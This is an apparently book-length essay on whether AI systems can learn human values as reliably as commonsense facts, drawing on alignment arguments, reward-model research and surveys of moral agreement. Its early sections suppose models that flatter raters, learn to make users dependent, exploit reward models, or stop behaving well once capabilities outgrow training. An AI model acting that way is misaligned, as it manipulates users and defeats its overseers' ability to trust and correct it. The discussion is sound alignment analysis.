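The fullest version of the contrast is in a 2026 essay by an AI researcher, which starts from the observation that engineers rarely know exactly what their training is teaching. Labels contain errors, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies nobody considered. Models still gain capabilities because capabilities lower almost any loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If an engineer accidentally trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model will be worse at predicting the weather than planned but will still have learned a lot. Even a model that learns to cheat a checker may become more capable by doing so.

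Good values don't have this advantage, and careless training may even select against them. A model with something like human empathy might question whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its time, and so score slightly worse than a model without such doubts. Raters may also reward agreeableness more than sincerity. MIRI had pointed out the same problem with ratings. People's errors are systematic, so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors, and a model that learns to get the highest ratings will learn to produce answers that people overrate.

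The essay then turns to what happens after training has gone slightly wrong, and compares two flaws. The first is in arithmetic. A model has learned to calculate logarithms properly, but a quirk in its training data has also taught it that the answers nearly always begin with 2. Asked for the base-10 logarithm of 50, which is about 1.699, it might write 2.699. If it goes on to use that number, it will soon be in trouble, since

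10^2.699 ≈ 500,

which is ten times too large. Perhaps a program won't run, or a simulated suspension bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. The model wants the simulation to work, so it looks for the error, finds the logarithm and ignores its habit the next time. Its trainers don't have to do anything.

The second flaw is in its values. Trainers wanted the model to care about being nice, but flattering the raters sometimes earned a better score. So the model came to value seeming nice and, where it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it notices this desire. It might decide to get rid of it, but it might equally decide to drop the niceness or blend the two into a new trait. It will decide using the values it already has, and no event like a bridge collapse will show it that it chose wrongly.

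People show the same asymmetry, according to the essay. Adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but is a hindrance in a maths test, so pupils try to calm themselves. People make no similar effort to bring their desire for sex back into line with reproduction, because reproduction was the "goal" of natural selection and need not be their own.

An obvious remedy is to give the model a desire to have whatever values its trainers want it to have. The essay accepts that this could work, but points out that the trainers would first have to instil that desire strongly enough to override the model's other desires. This would still be much less to instil than a complete list of human values. If the trainers succeeded, the model would treat its taste for dependent users as it treats its wrong logarithm, as a mistake to find and fix. The remedy therefore weakens the claim that values offer no shortcut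 like good reasoning, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to instil the desire it depends on.

The essay also slightly overstates how well reality corrects factual beliefs. Doctors bled patients for all sorts of illnesses for some two thousand years, and did not conclude from the deaths that bleeding was useless. The evidence was hard to read because many patients recovered anyway, others would have died whatever the doctor did, and no doctor could see what would have happened without the bleeding. Reality corrects a belief quickly when the belief leads to a failure that is prompt and easy to trace, as mistakes about the pan and the logarithm do. A robot's belief that old people are happier with fewer visitors is also factual, but it might not lead to such a failure.

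Soares describes the asymmetry in terms of an attractor, a state that systems tend to reach from many starting points. Different kinds of training all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, so capable systems develop similar skills. But their goals can still differ, and no second attractor draws those goals towards what people want. He imagines a company that trains a model on moral dilemmas and finds that it handles them as well as other questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but then the model's abilities jump beyond anything in its training and it stops behaving well.

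For this reason he doesn't count correct answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he said so in advance. He also admits an inconvenient consequence, that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. It's reasonable to refuse to infer a system's goals from its answers. But if several more years of good answers wouldn't count against his view, they can't support it either, and for the time being it has to rest on theory and on the comparison with evolution. (Soares does say that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.)

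### The case that values are easier

Another AI researcher gives five reasons to believe nearly the opposite, that a system's ability to judge outcomes should carry over to new situations better than its ability to bring them about. The idea came from a paper on training with human feedback, which conjectured in passing that reward models usually generalize better than the models they score.

Reward models are often small and easy to train. Developers may need to add only a simple layer to a language model, whereas the language model itself takes enormous effort to train. This is decent evidence that a trained language model already represents much of what people approve of and that the added layer only has to extract it. But this is evidence about stated values, since the layer learns to match people's ratings.

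A cautious robot can also handle uncertainty about values more easily than uncertainty about the world. If it doesn't know whether an action is good, it can usually do fine by assuming the action is bad and avoiding it. But if it never tries anything unfamiliar because it is unsure how the world works, it will achieve very little. I find this persuasive when the robot is deciding whether to rearrange the old woman's bedroom. It is less persuasive when she is lying on the floor and may or may not want an ambulance, because the robot doesn't know whether doing nothing is good either.

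The researcher adds that judging is generally easier than producing. Checking a proof is less work than finding one, and it is much easier to see that a peaceful old age would be good than to arrange one. One reply, from MIRI's list, is that a powerful system may propose plans whose consequences people can't foresee, so they can't judge a plan by examining it. The old woman can easily judge a future described to her, but the robot gives her a schedule of pills and visits, and she has to guess what future it will lead to.

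The researcher's remaining two reasons are about people. The first is that human problems mostly come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and seldom from mistaking bad situations for good ones. The second is that children know what they want long before they can bring it about. Neither reason seems very strong. Not knowing what you want sounds like a difficulty about values, and the Pennsylvania delegates who voted in 1838 to deny black men the vote did mistake a bad outcome for a good one. A small child's certainty that she wants a biscuit is also little evidence of how hard it is to learn what is fair to her brother.

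The researcher offered the five reasons against the idea that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment, which Yudkowsky presents in MIRI's list as the central result of his contrast between beliefs and goals. The reasons succeed only in part. They make it unlikely that machines will stop understanding our values as they grow more capable, but Yudkowsky says he never expected that. His claim is about what a system will try to achieve, and judging outcomes well doesn't determine that. The researcher also acknowledges that a reward model that generalizes well may still have weak points, and that a more powerful model trained directly against it, with nothing to restrain it, could find them. The researcher considers such a gap in power typical of current systems and doesn't claim to understand fully how training instils values in the habits that drive an agent's behavior.

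One analysis attributes part of the disagreement between the two positions to different assumptions about the AI. The ability to recognize what people want is very useful in a system that they watch closely and keep correcting, whereas a system that works alone for long periods and teaches itself will keep improving its skills after people stop scoring its choices. The analysis is mostly pessimistic because it treats the more independent kind as more likely.

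### What a stove can teach a language model

The phrase "reality bites back" suggests a learner that touches things. Language models acquired most of their commonsense in another way, by predicting text, and the training signal there is the same for facts and values. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is

loss = −ln *p*.

A language model might be trained on the sentences "She touched the lit stove and burned her hand" and "Locking his mother out of her own kitchen was cruel". If it gives the last word of each a probability of 0.2, its loss is 1.61 on both words. Training makes "hand" and "cruel" more likely in these contexts by the same procedure, because the loss formula is the same whether a sentence describes or evaluates.

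A language model learns about hot stoves from what people write, not by getting burned. It is trained to predict that writing, so if people keep writing that lightning never strikes the same place twice, the model will do better by expecting "twice", even though lightning hits tall buildings again and again. Writing about stoves was mostly accurate before any model read it, because some of the writers had been burned and the others had heard about it. Writing about cruelty also reflects a long history of correction, but that correction came from other people, who objected, argued, punished and forgave.

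The supposed difference therefore largely disappears for the kind of learning that gave machines commonsense. A model can learn which actions people call cruel by the same method, and from the same books, as it learns which objects people call hot. This supports Barnett's side of the argument about stated values. Text about stoves may still be better evidence about stoves than text about cruelty is about what is really wrong, but this raises the earlier question of what makes a value judgement correct, which arises however the learner was trained.

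The difference between values and beliefs reappears when a system acts on what it has learned. Suppose two robots behave identically throughout training, but one wants the old woman to flourish and the other wants her to depend on it. Training scores behavior, so it can't tell them apart. It also can't tell apart two robots with different beliefs about an unfamiliar kind of stove if those beliefs never made a difference in training. But when these two robots cook on that stove, one will burn the dinner and have reason to revise its belief. The robot that wants dependence may get what it wants, so someone else has to notice and object for the problem to be corrected.

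Some commenters on these debates have made the related point that language models tend to pick up human purposes along with human methods, because they learn to do things largely by absorbing how people do them. One commenter accepted this but doubted that it would extend to systems that learn in other ways. That doubt matters more now that developers train language models heavily on tasks where the models can find their own methods.

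### Answers a program can check

Mathematics and programming are the main examples. Developers can use a simple program to compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the stored right answer, or they can run the model's code against a set of tests. They call training on the results of these checks training on verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards, mostly for correct answers, to train a language model called R1-Zero. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition for high-school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

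DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at that stage because it had found that a model could exploit them during long training. It did use them when it trained the finished R1 to be helpful and harmless. Simple programs can tell whether two numbers match but not whether a reply to a frightened patient was kind.

Developers have tried to narrow this gap with rubrics, lists of specific things a good answer should do. OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations for its *HealthBench* (2025) test, and used a language model to decide which criteria each reply met. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal for medical and scientific questions. In its simplest form, the reward is

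r = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that an answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose the developers of the home-care robot give a weight of 5 to letting the old woman choose, 3 to preventing burns and 2 to keeping her daughter informed. If the robot cooks for her and tells her daughter, it meets the last two criteria and scores 0.5. If it lets her cook alone and tells her daughter, it scores 0.7. If the developers swap the weights on choice and burns, cooking for her scores 0.7 and letting her cook scores 0.5, although the judge has found the same facts.

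A rubric turns one vague question about whether the robot behaved well into several narrower ones, and a model judge may answer many of those reliably. But the rubric doesn't determine how much each answer should count, so the daughter and the doctor could accept every finding the judge made and still disagree about the score.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, tried to ground a model judge in checkable facts. Its 2025 report on *Kimi K2* describes a model that compares its own answers against rubrics to provide a reward for tasks without a stored solution. The company kept updating the judge with results from tasks that did have one. This training might well make the judge weigh evidence more carefully and reward confident nonsense less often, but correct answers in algebra can't teach it how much burn risk is worth accepting to preserve an old woman's independence.

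Commenters on Barnett's post argued sharply about judges of this kind. A sceptic pointed out that "ask GPT-4 what's good" is a short instruction, but so is "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers", and nobody thinks that a telephone solves the alignment problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow, doesn't know the circumstances and may be less intelligent than the system asking for advice, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning at every step. I think this does make a language model more convenient to consult, but the sceptic is right that convenience doesn't make the advice correct, and a judge that shares the system's knowledge may also share its blind spots.

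How easily a question can be checked doesn't depend only on whether it concerns facts or values, however. No program can easily verify that a woman who winced was in pain, or that a treatment will help her in ten years' time, though both are questions of fact. It is fairly easy to check whether the robot met some standards of conduct, such as not opening her post or not telling her daughter anything false. Even in programming, tests cover only the cases their author thought of. For training, whether a judgement is factual or evaluative may therefore matter less than whether someone can check it easily and independently of the system that made it.

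People can do much of that checking themselves while they understand the work. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, they still could with the models of its time. Reviewers sometimes wanted a model's help with long records of what another model had done, but only because there was so much to read. Checking is harder when people can't assess a system's work by reading it. They can still test a bridge it designs by loading it and measuring how far it bends. If it plans the old woman's next ten years, they can measure her weight and count her falls, but they will still have to decide whether it was a good life for her.

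## What surveys show about agreement on everyday facts and on values

Of the alleged differences between values and commonsense knowledge, the level of disagreement is the easiest to measure. Supposedly, almost everyone knows that stoves can burn you, but people disagree about values, as the old woman's daughter and doctor do about dinner. Yet for decades researchers tested machines for commonsense knowledge without measuring how much of it people share.

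### Scoring 4,407 candidates for common sense

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) gathered 4,407 short statements that somebody had offered as obvious, or at least as plausible enough to persuade people. Some came from ATOMIC, the collection Choi's group used to train COMET. Others came from news stories, books of aphorisms, American campaign emails and people asked to write down something everyone knows. They recruited 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

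Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, set out the scoring in detail. Let d be the share of raters who agree with a statement. Its *consensus* score is

c = 2 × |d − 0.5|,

which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. Its *awareness* score, a, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The overall score, which the researchers call commonsensicality, is

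m = √(c × a).

For example, 12 of 21 raters agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", so the share agreeing, d, is 0.57 and the consensus, c, is only 0.14. Even if every rater had predicted the majority correctly, the statement would have scored only √0.14, or about 38 percent. "Experience is imperative to run a country" scored much higher. Of its 22 raters, 19 agreed and 21 expected most people to agree, which gives a consensus of 73 percent, an awareness of 95 percent and an overall score of 83 percent. The formula does not measure whether a statement is true, and a statement that everybody rejects scores as high as one that everybody accepts.

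The median statement scored 70 percent. To reach that score, about three in four raters must give the same answer, or more if some of them misjudge the majority view. *Common sense is not actually very common*, an article about the study, reports that about 44 percent of the statements met a threshold of 75 percent, and only 6.6 percent did when everyone had to agree.

The smaller figure probably overstates how divided people are. Each statement had about 23 raters, and a single careless click could disqualify it. If 98 percent of the population accepts a statement, the chance that 23 randomly chosen people all accept it is 0.98^23, or about 63 percent, so more than a third of such statements would fail the test.

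### Sharing a whole set of beliefs

Whiting and Watts also asked how many beliefs a group holds in common. They looked for a fraction p of the people who all give the same response to a fraction q of the statements. *Commonsensicality*, an explainer from the researchers' lab, CSSLab, describes a response as combining two answers, whether a person accepts the statement and whether they think others do. Two people who accept a statement but disagree about whether others accept it therefore don't count as sharing the belief.

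Measuring directly how many statements groups of people agree on would have taken about nine million ratings, but the researchers had 102,300. They trained a statistical model to predict the rest, then searched for the largest groups with identical responses. In a set of reading-group slides titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu (2024) reports that in a sample of 50 statements, about 8 percent of people shared a quarter of them and almost nobody shared half. According to Liu, the researchers consider even these figures too high because their model tended to overestimate agreement.

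Whiting told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own". That may be true of whole sets of beliefs, but it is compatible with a lot of agreement about each one. A quarter of 50 statements is about 13. If everyone independently gave the most common response to each of those 13 with a probability of 0.82, the share who gave it to all of them would be

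0.82^13 ≈ 0.08.

This is only an illustration, because real responses aren't independent and the search selects the statements that fit best. Penn Today also reports that larger groups had fewer beliefs in common. That is bound to happen, since adding a member to a group can reduce the number of beliefs everyone shares but can't increase it.

For a machine that learns from text, agreement on single statements matters more than agreement on whole sets of them. Millions of people know that a dropped glass breaks, and the machine can learn this from what they write even if no two of them agree about everything else.

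### Facts and opinions under the same test

The study is useful here because the same people answered the same two questions about every kind of statement. Whiting and Watts had online participants sort the statements in six ways, including into "positive" statements about how the world is and "normative" ones. But the normative group is broad, covering 3,191 of the 4,407 statements, from the golden rule to advice not to wear a bathing suit to the office.

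The division between fact and opinion is closer to the dispute about ground truth, because a fact here is something that people can show to be correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's opinion. According to Nguyen and colleagues, facts scored 9.38 points higher than opinions on average (95 percent confidence interval 7.72 to 10.93). Statements about the physical world also scored higher than statements about social life. Liu's slides list technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones.

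So agreement is greater where there is a ground truth, but nine points is a modest gap when the median statement scores 70. This may not be the gap that matters most for values, because the opinions included matters of taste, such as which of two bridges is prettier. Some of the statements were politically contested, but each was included because someone thought it obvious or persuasive. A list of questions that divide families and parliaments would presumably show a wider gap.

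The study also found that age, sex, income and politics made little difference to a person's score, but people who were better at reading others' emotions scored higher. Similar scores don't show that Democrats and Republicans share the same commonsense, because the score counts how often a person sides with the majority, and two groups could do so equally often on different statements.

Nguyen and colleagues found another sign of disagreement when they repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and scored every statement separately from each half's ratings. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so chance alone would lower the figure. The standard correction for using half the raters raises the correlation to (2 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.60), or 0.75.

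All but ten of the people originally recruited lived in the United States, and commonsense varies more across the world. *Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of practical knowledge about physical things that 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote by hand in more than 100 languages. In the part that the researchers wrote separately for each language, over half of the questions mention local foods, customs or other cultural features. Some other everyday beliefs are similar across countries. *I See Sick People* asked 19,217 people in 58 countries which senses they would use to tell whether someone was ill during a flu outbreak. The ranking of the senses was strongly consistent across countries, with sight first, then hearing, touch, smell and taste.

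Differences in local knowledge, though, are mostly not disagreements. Someone in Oslo may not know how to steam a Ghanaian dumpling, but a model can learn the method from Ghanaian cooks without contradicting anyone in Norway. Conflicts of value are more often about an act that both sides understand, as the daughter and the doctor both understand what cooking dinner involves.

### Moral questions across countries

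*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known large survey of moral choices. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who would die, making nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Nearly everywhere, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, which means they spared the young in roughly three choices in four. This preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included many in East Asia and the Middle East.

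The visitors were volunteers and tended to be young, male and educated, so they don't represent their countries. The website also forced them to favor one side. When Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people choose a car that treats both sides equally, many did, so some of the preferences the survey measured may have resulted from the forced choice.

A related study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad and colleagues, 2020), used older dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the average country, about 81 percent of people would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, and about 51 percent would push a man off a bridge to stop it. People in every country found the first act more acceptable, but the share who accepted the second varied a good deal between countries. People can therefore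 agree on which of two acts is worse and still disagree about whether to do either.

Questions about personal morality produce much larger differences. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries whether they considered various behaviors morally unacceptable. The median share across countries who said yes was 78 percent for an extramarital affair and 14 percent for using contraceptives. For homosexuality, the share was 98 percent in Ghana and 6 percent in Spain, a wider gap than two countries are likely to show on any everyday belief about stoves or gravity.

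Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared 76 countries using World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022. They found that the countries' values had moved further apart, above all on tolerance and self-expression. In one question, people choose from a list the qualities they think are especially important for children to learn at home. Between early and later rounds, the share choosing obedience fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Because people could choose only a few qualities, most of the Australians who passed over obedience probably ranked other qualities higher rather than rejecting it.

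### How often raters agree with one another

The raters whose choices train reward models also disagree. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, its raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A separate group, whose judgements OpenAI didn't use in training, agreed about 77 percent of the time. In a similar 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's paid raters only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

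Relatively little of this disagreement may be about values. Raters may disagree because one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to read, or because two good answers are so alike that they are more or less guessing. Raters who agree may only share a bias toward long and confident answers. A developer can't tell from either figure how people would divide over euthanasia or the old woman's stove.

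### How a dataset can produce agreement

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test called ETHICS. Its commonsense morality section asks whether a person in a short story does something clearly wrong. Workers in English-speaking countries wrote and judged the stories, and the researchers removed those on which the judges disagreed. For longer stories, they used posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and kept only those on which nearly all voters agreed. When people in India took the commonsense morality test, 93.9 percent of their answers matched the official ones. Language models later did well on it too.

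The Indian result is real evidence that people on two continents share many moral judgements. It can't show how many they share, because the researchers had already removed most of the cases likely to cause trouble. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Take 1,000 stories. In 600 of them, 95 percent of people give the same verdict, and in the other 400, only 60 percent do. A new person will match the majority verdict on

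(0.6 × 95) + (0.4 × 60) = 81 percent

of the stories. Now have five people judge each story, and keep it only if they are unanimous. About 464 of the easy stories survive, but only about 35 of the contested ones. The new person now matches the official verdict 92 percent of the time, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

This was sensible because the researchers wanted to know whether a model had learned the moral judgements that people share, and a test with disputed answers would have marked models down for taking the wrong side. Test designers do the same with commonsense. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of commonsense tests in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* used a test that covers matters such as camping and visits to the dentist and lists values among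 its nine categories of commonsense. So part of the apparent contrast between agreed facts and disputed values arises because designers give each question about the everyday world a single correct answer.

### Why the percentages don't line up

These numbers come from instruments that measure agreement differently, so they can't be ranked directly. The table shows how three divisions of opinion score on three common measures.

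| How people divide | Share on the majority side | Consensus score | Chance that two random people agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 to 43 | 57% | 14% | 51% |
| 75 to 25 | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| 95 to 5 | 95% | 90% | 91% |

OpenAI's 73 percent was the rate at which pairs of people agreed, so it belongs in the last column. If every comparison had split the labellers in the same proportion, about 84 percent would have been on the majority side each time. Whiting and Watts's median statement could have had as few as 75 percent on one side, but this doesn't show that people agree more about chatbots than about commonsense, because the questions may not have been equally hard or the people equally typical.

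A fair comparison would give the same people one test covering both facts and values, with questions drawn from ordinary life and none removed for being contested. Whiting and Watts came closer to this than anyone else discussed here. They found a difference in the direction the sceptics expect, but no sharp division between shared facts and private values.

### Disagreeing about principles, cases and facts

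Herodotus tells a story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said nothing would persuade them. He then asked some Indians called the Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, what it would take for them to burn the bodies instead. They begged him not to speak of such a thing. The two peoples disagreed about what to do with a body, but both thought you must honour your father when he dies.

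Much of the recorded disagreement about values may come from people applying a shared principle to different customs, and some of it, like the daughter's and the doctor's, may be partly about facts. But people can share every principle on a list and still rank them differently, as the survey on obedience suggests. The division between Ghana and Spain is also hard to explain as just a mistake about consequences, unless a belief about what God commands counts as factual.

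Societies widely agree on the short list itself. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. The records contained 962 moral judgements of such behaviour, all but one of them positive.

This much agreement may be enough for part of Barnett's argument, because developers don't need to settle what Ghanaians and Spaniards think of each other if their machine only has to avoid killing, imprisoning or robbing people.

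However, people agree about gross wrongs partly because the words for them already imply that the act is wrong. Almost everyone condemns murder, but people disagree about whether abortion or helping a dying man to end his life is murder. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to imprison an old woman, but some of them would lock her front door at night if she had dementia and wandered into the road. Agreement can also exclude the people it affects. Black men, for example, had no say in the Pennsylvania delegates' vote of 1838.

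The inference from commonsense to values therefore still holds for clear cases, but it is weaker for everyday decisions where a machine must weigh one good thing against another. Most of a home-care robot's decisions would be of this kind.

### Training on judgements that conflict

Developers usually deal with disagreement among raters by averaging their preferences. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer that the robot let the old woman cook, and 40 percent prefer that it cook for her. The standard reward model scores the first option higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference in scores reflects the size of the majority, but a robot that always takes the highest-scoring option will let her cook every time, just as it would if the vote had been 99 to 1. The average can even go against what most people want. Averaging is tolerable when raters differ mostly through carelessness, because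 mistakes tend to cancel out, but it is much harder to defend when the minority has fully understood the question.

Other researchers try to keep the different viewpoints separate. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), Sorensen and colleagues had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties that might bear on 31,000 everyday situations. It produced about 218,000 entries, and human checkers judged 91 percent of them to be good. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the results. For lying to a friend to spare her feelings, such a model might list honesty as a reason against the lie and kindness as a reason for it. The list shows people why a case is hard, but it doesn't show how much each consideration matters.

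In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues report that the usual training after the text-prediction stage can make models worse at matching a range of human answers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, where many models answered yes or no with near certainty to statements that divided people. *Spectrum Tuning* proposes training models on more than 90 tasks that require matching a whole distribution of answers, such as how a population would vote.

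The ratings themselves may also be at fault. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models. A rater's choice between two answers that express nearly the same values reveals little about her own. The researchers therefore deliberately generated answers that differed, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them. This is the opposite of filtering for agreement, and it seems a better way to find out how much people disagree.

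A chatbot can use such knowledge by describing several reasonable positions or by adapting to the person it is talking to. The robot has fewer options because it has to cook dinner, and adapting to either the old woman or her daughter means taking that person's side.

People can choose rules together before a machine applies them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organizers turned the widely supported statements into a written set of principles and trained a model to follow it. About half of the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for its own models. This procedure selects for agreement much as ETHICS did, but it does so openly, and its purpose is to choose rules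 rather than to test a claim about what people share. Its authority depends on who takes part, and a group of Americans can't represent people in Pakistan.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the people affected by a system negotiate standards for its particular role. People who disagree about dinner might still agree on who should decide. In many countries, a competent adult is allowed to take risks in her own kitchen, and a daughter who would choose differently can accept that rule. The robot's developers could train it to respect the rule without first deciding how much independence is worth. They would still need to specify when unsteady hands or a failing memory make the mother incompetent to decide, and whether the neighbours get a say if she lives in a block of flats and sometimes forgets to turn off the gas.

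## What reflection, time and persuasion do to values

In 1954 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and 41 percent said yes. By 1999 the figure was 92 percent. In 1958 Gallup asked whether people approved of marriage between black and white people, and 4 percent did. By 2021, 94 percent did.

A machine trained on the writing of the 1950s would have learned outdated answers to both questions. Its answer about smoking would have been wrong even then, because cigarettes were already causing cancer, and doctors could show this by following smokers and non-smokers for years. Most people today would say its answer about marriage was just as wrong, but they are judging it by their current values, as the majority in 1958 would have judged today's answer by theirs.

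Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* lists the way values change over lifetimes and generations among the obstacles to teaching them to machines. Commonsense changes too, so change can't be the whole obstacle. Forty years ago everyone knew that a telephone was for talking to people, and now people also use it to pay for things and find their way. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35 to 81 percent between 2011 and 2019. Opinion about interracial marriage took decades to move that far, so values don't always change faster. Developers can also retrain a machine on recent text, which would update its knowledge of people's stated values as well as of telephones.

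Values change in a less regular direction than factual beliefs do. In the General Social Survey, which has put the same questions to Americans since the early 1970s, about 73 percent said in 1973 that sex between two adults of the same sex is always wrong. That share rose to nearly 78 percent in the late 1980s, then fell to about a third by 2018. The share who thought extramarital sex always wrong grew from about 70 percent to about 80 percent in the 2000s. The difference isn't clean, because factual opinion can also become less accurate, as when a rumour about a vaccine spreads.

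The remaining difference is the standard for judging whether a change was right. The new belief about telephones is right because telephones changed, and the new belief about smoking is right because it fits how cigarettes have always affected lungs. Some of the change in views on interracial marriage was like the change about smoking, since many people in 1958 believed false things about race. But someone could have given up all those false beliefs and still objected to interracial marriage, and it is much less clear what would have shown that person to be mistaken.

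### Reflecting without an answer key

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a way to improve moral views without an outside standard. You adjust your judgements and principles until they agree with each other, and he called the result reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this approach as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

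Suppose the old woman's daughter uses it to decide whether her mother should cook. She starts with her considered judgements, which she made when she was well informed, calm and had nothing to gain. She ignores what she thought in the ambulance after the last burn, and Rawls would let her drop any judgement she isn't confident about. Then she looks for a principle that explains the rest, perhaps "prevent serious harm whenever you can". It fits her views about gas taps and loose stair carpets, but it would also require her to hide her brother's motorcycle keys, which she thinks would be outrageous. She can change her mind about the motorcycle or add an exception to the principle for risks that a competent adult has chosen.

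In the narrow version of the method, she would stop once a principle fitted her first judgements after minor corrections. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and findings from psychology and other sciences. All her judgements and principles remain open to revision. Rawls called even convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance "provisional fixed points", and he allowed that someone's sense of justice might change radically.

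An argument affects the daughter's equilibrium only if it persuades her. The starting point may also matter a lot. The Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is slightly drawn to equality. If he drops every judgement he isn't confident about, he will discard those that might have changed his mind. Rawls didn't assume that everyone who reflected this way would reach the same principles, or that anyone would finish reflecting.

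### Leaving the reflection to a machine

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very capable machine could work out where everyone's reflection would lead, a target he named coherent extrapolated volition. In a simple case from his paper, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine with this information, designed to get Fred what he is after, would give him box B. In the full proposal, the machine goes much further and predicts what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It repeats this prediction and takes its goals from the wishes that converge.

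Yudkowsky saw that people's extrapolated wishes might not converge. He used "spread" for cases where the machine can't predict which of several things a person would come to want, and "muddle" for wishes that still contradict one another after extrapolation. He also thought it should take less agreement to stop the machine from acting than to make it act.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum essay, objects that nobody can yet tell whether the process would converge, or whether it would converge on a single result. It adds that Yudkowsky reportedly considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it, though no replacement has been widely accepted.

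Joe Carlsmith was inclined to believe that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he questions whether this view gives a single, definite answer. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without false statements or logical errors. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you know the novel would convert you too. It is hard to say whether your idealized self would read it, because you might call it brainwashing beforehand but would call it insight afterwards.

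It doesn't help to require that your ideal self read everything, because the order may matter. Suppose the daughter's support for letting her mother cook stands at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each powerful argument she hears moves her halfway towards its conclusion. If she hears the case for safety (0) and then the case for independence (100), she goes

50 → 25 → 62.5.

If she hears them in the opposite order, she goes

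50 → 75 → 37.5.

She has heard the same two arguments either way, but she ends up on different sides. People don't reason by this rule, and the example shows only that having all the information need not determine which side a person ends up on. Her belief about how often people of her mother's age burn themselves could also end up in two different places, but then she could look up the figures and see which was closer.

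You might try to avoid this by choosing the right procedure for reflection, but Carlsmith can't find a neutral way to choose one. You could use the one you favor now, but you may be torn between several or favor a bad one. If you instead use the one your ideal self would favor, that test is circular and far too easy to pass. For example, someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could later endorse the brainwashing as what showed her the right values.

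Carlsmith considers two replies. The routes may converge, so that what you read first doesn't much matter as long as you avoid obvious missteps. Or convergence may be unnecessary. Hardly any plausible version of him would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so he can call those things mistakes even if his ideal selves disagree about much else. A commenter on the essay suggested a compromise in which people improve their situation in small steps, and the people at each stage approve the next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable, and the commenter admitted that even the small steps involve value judgements.

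The second reply seems stronger, because seeing that it is partly true doesn't require an impossible thought experiment. But it helps little with the daughter's question, since some of her ideal selves would support one answer and some the other.

### Starting from what evolved

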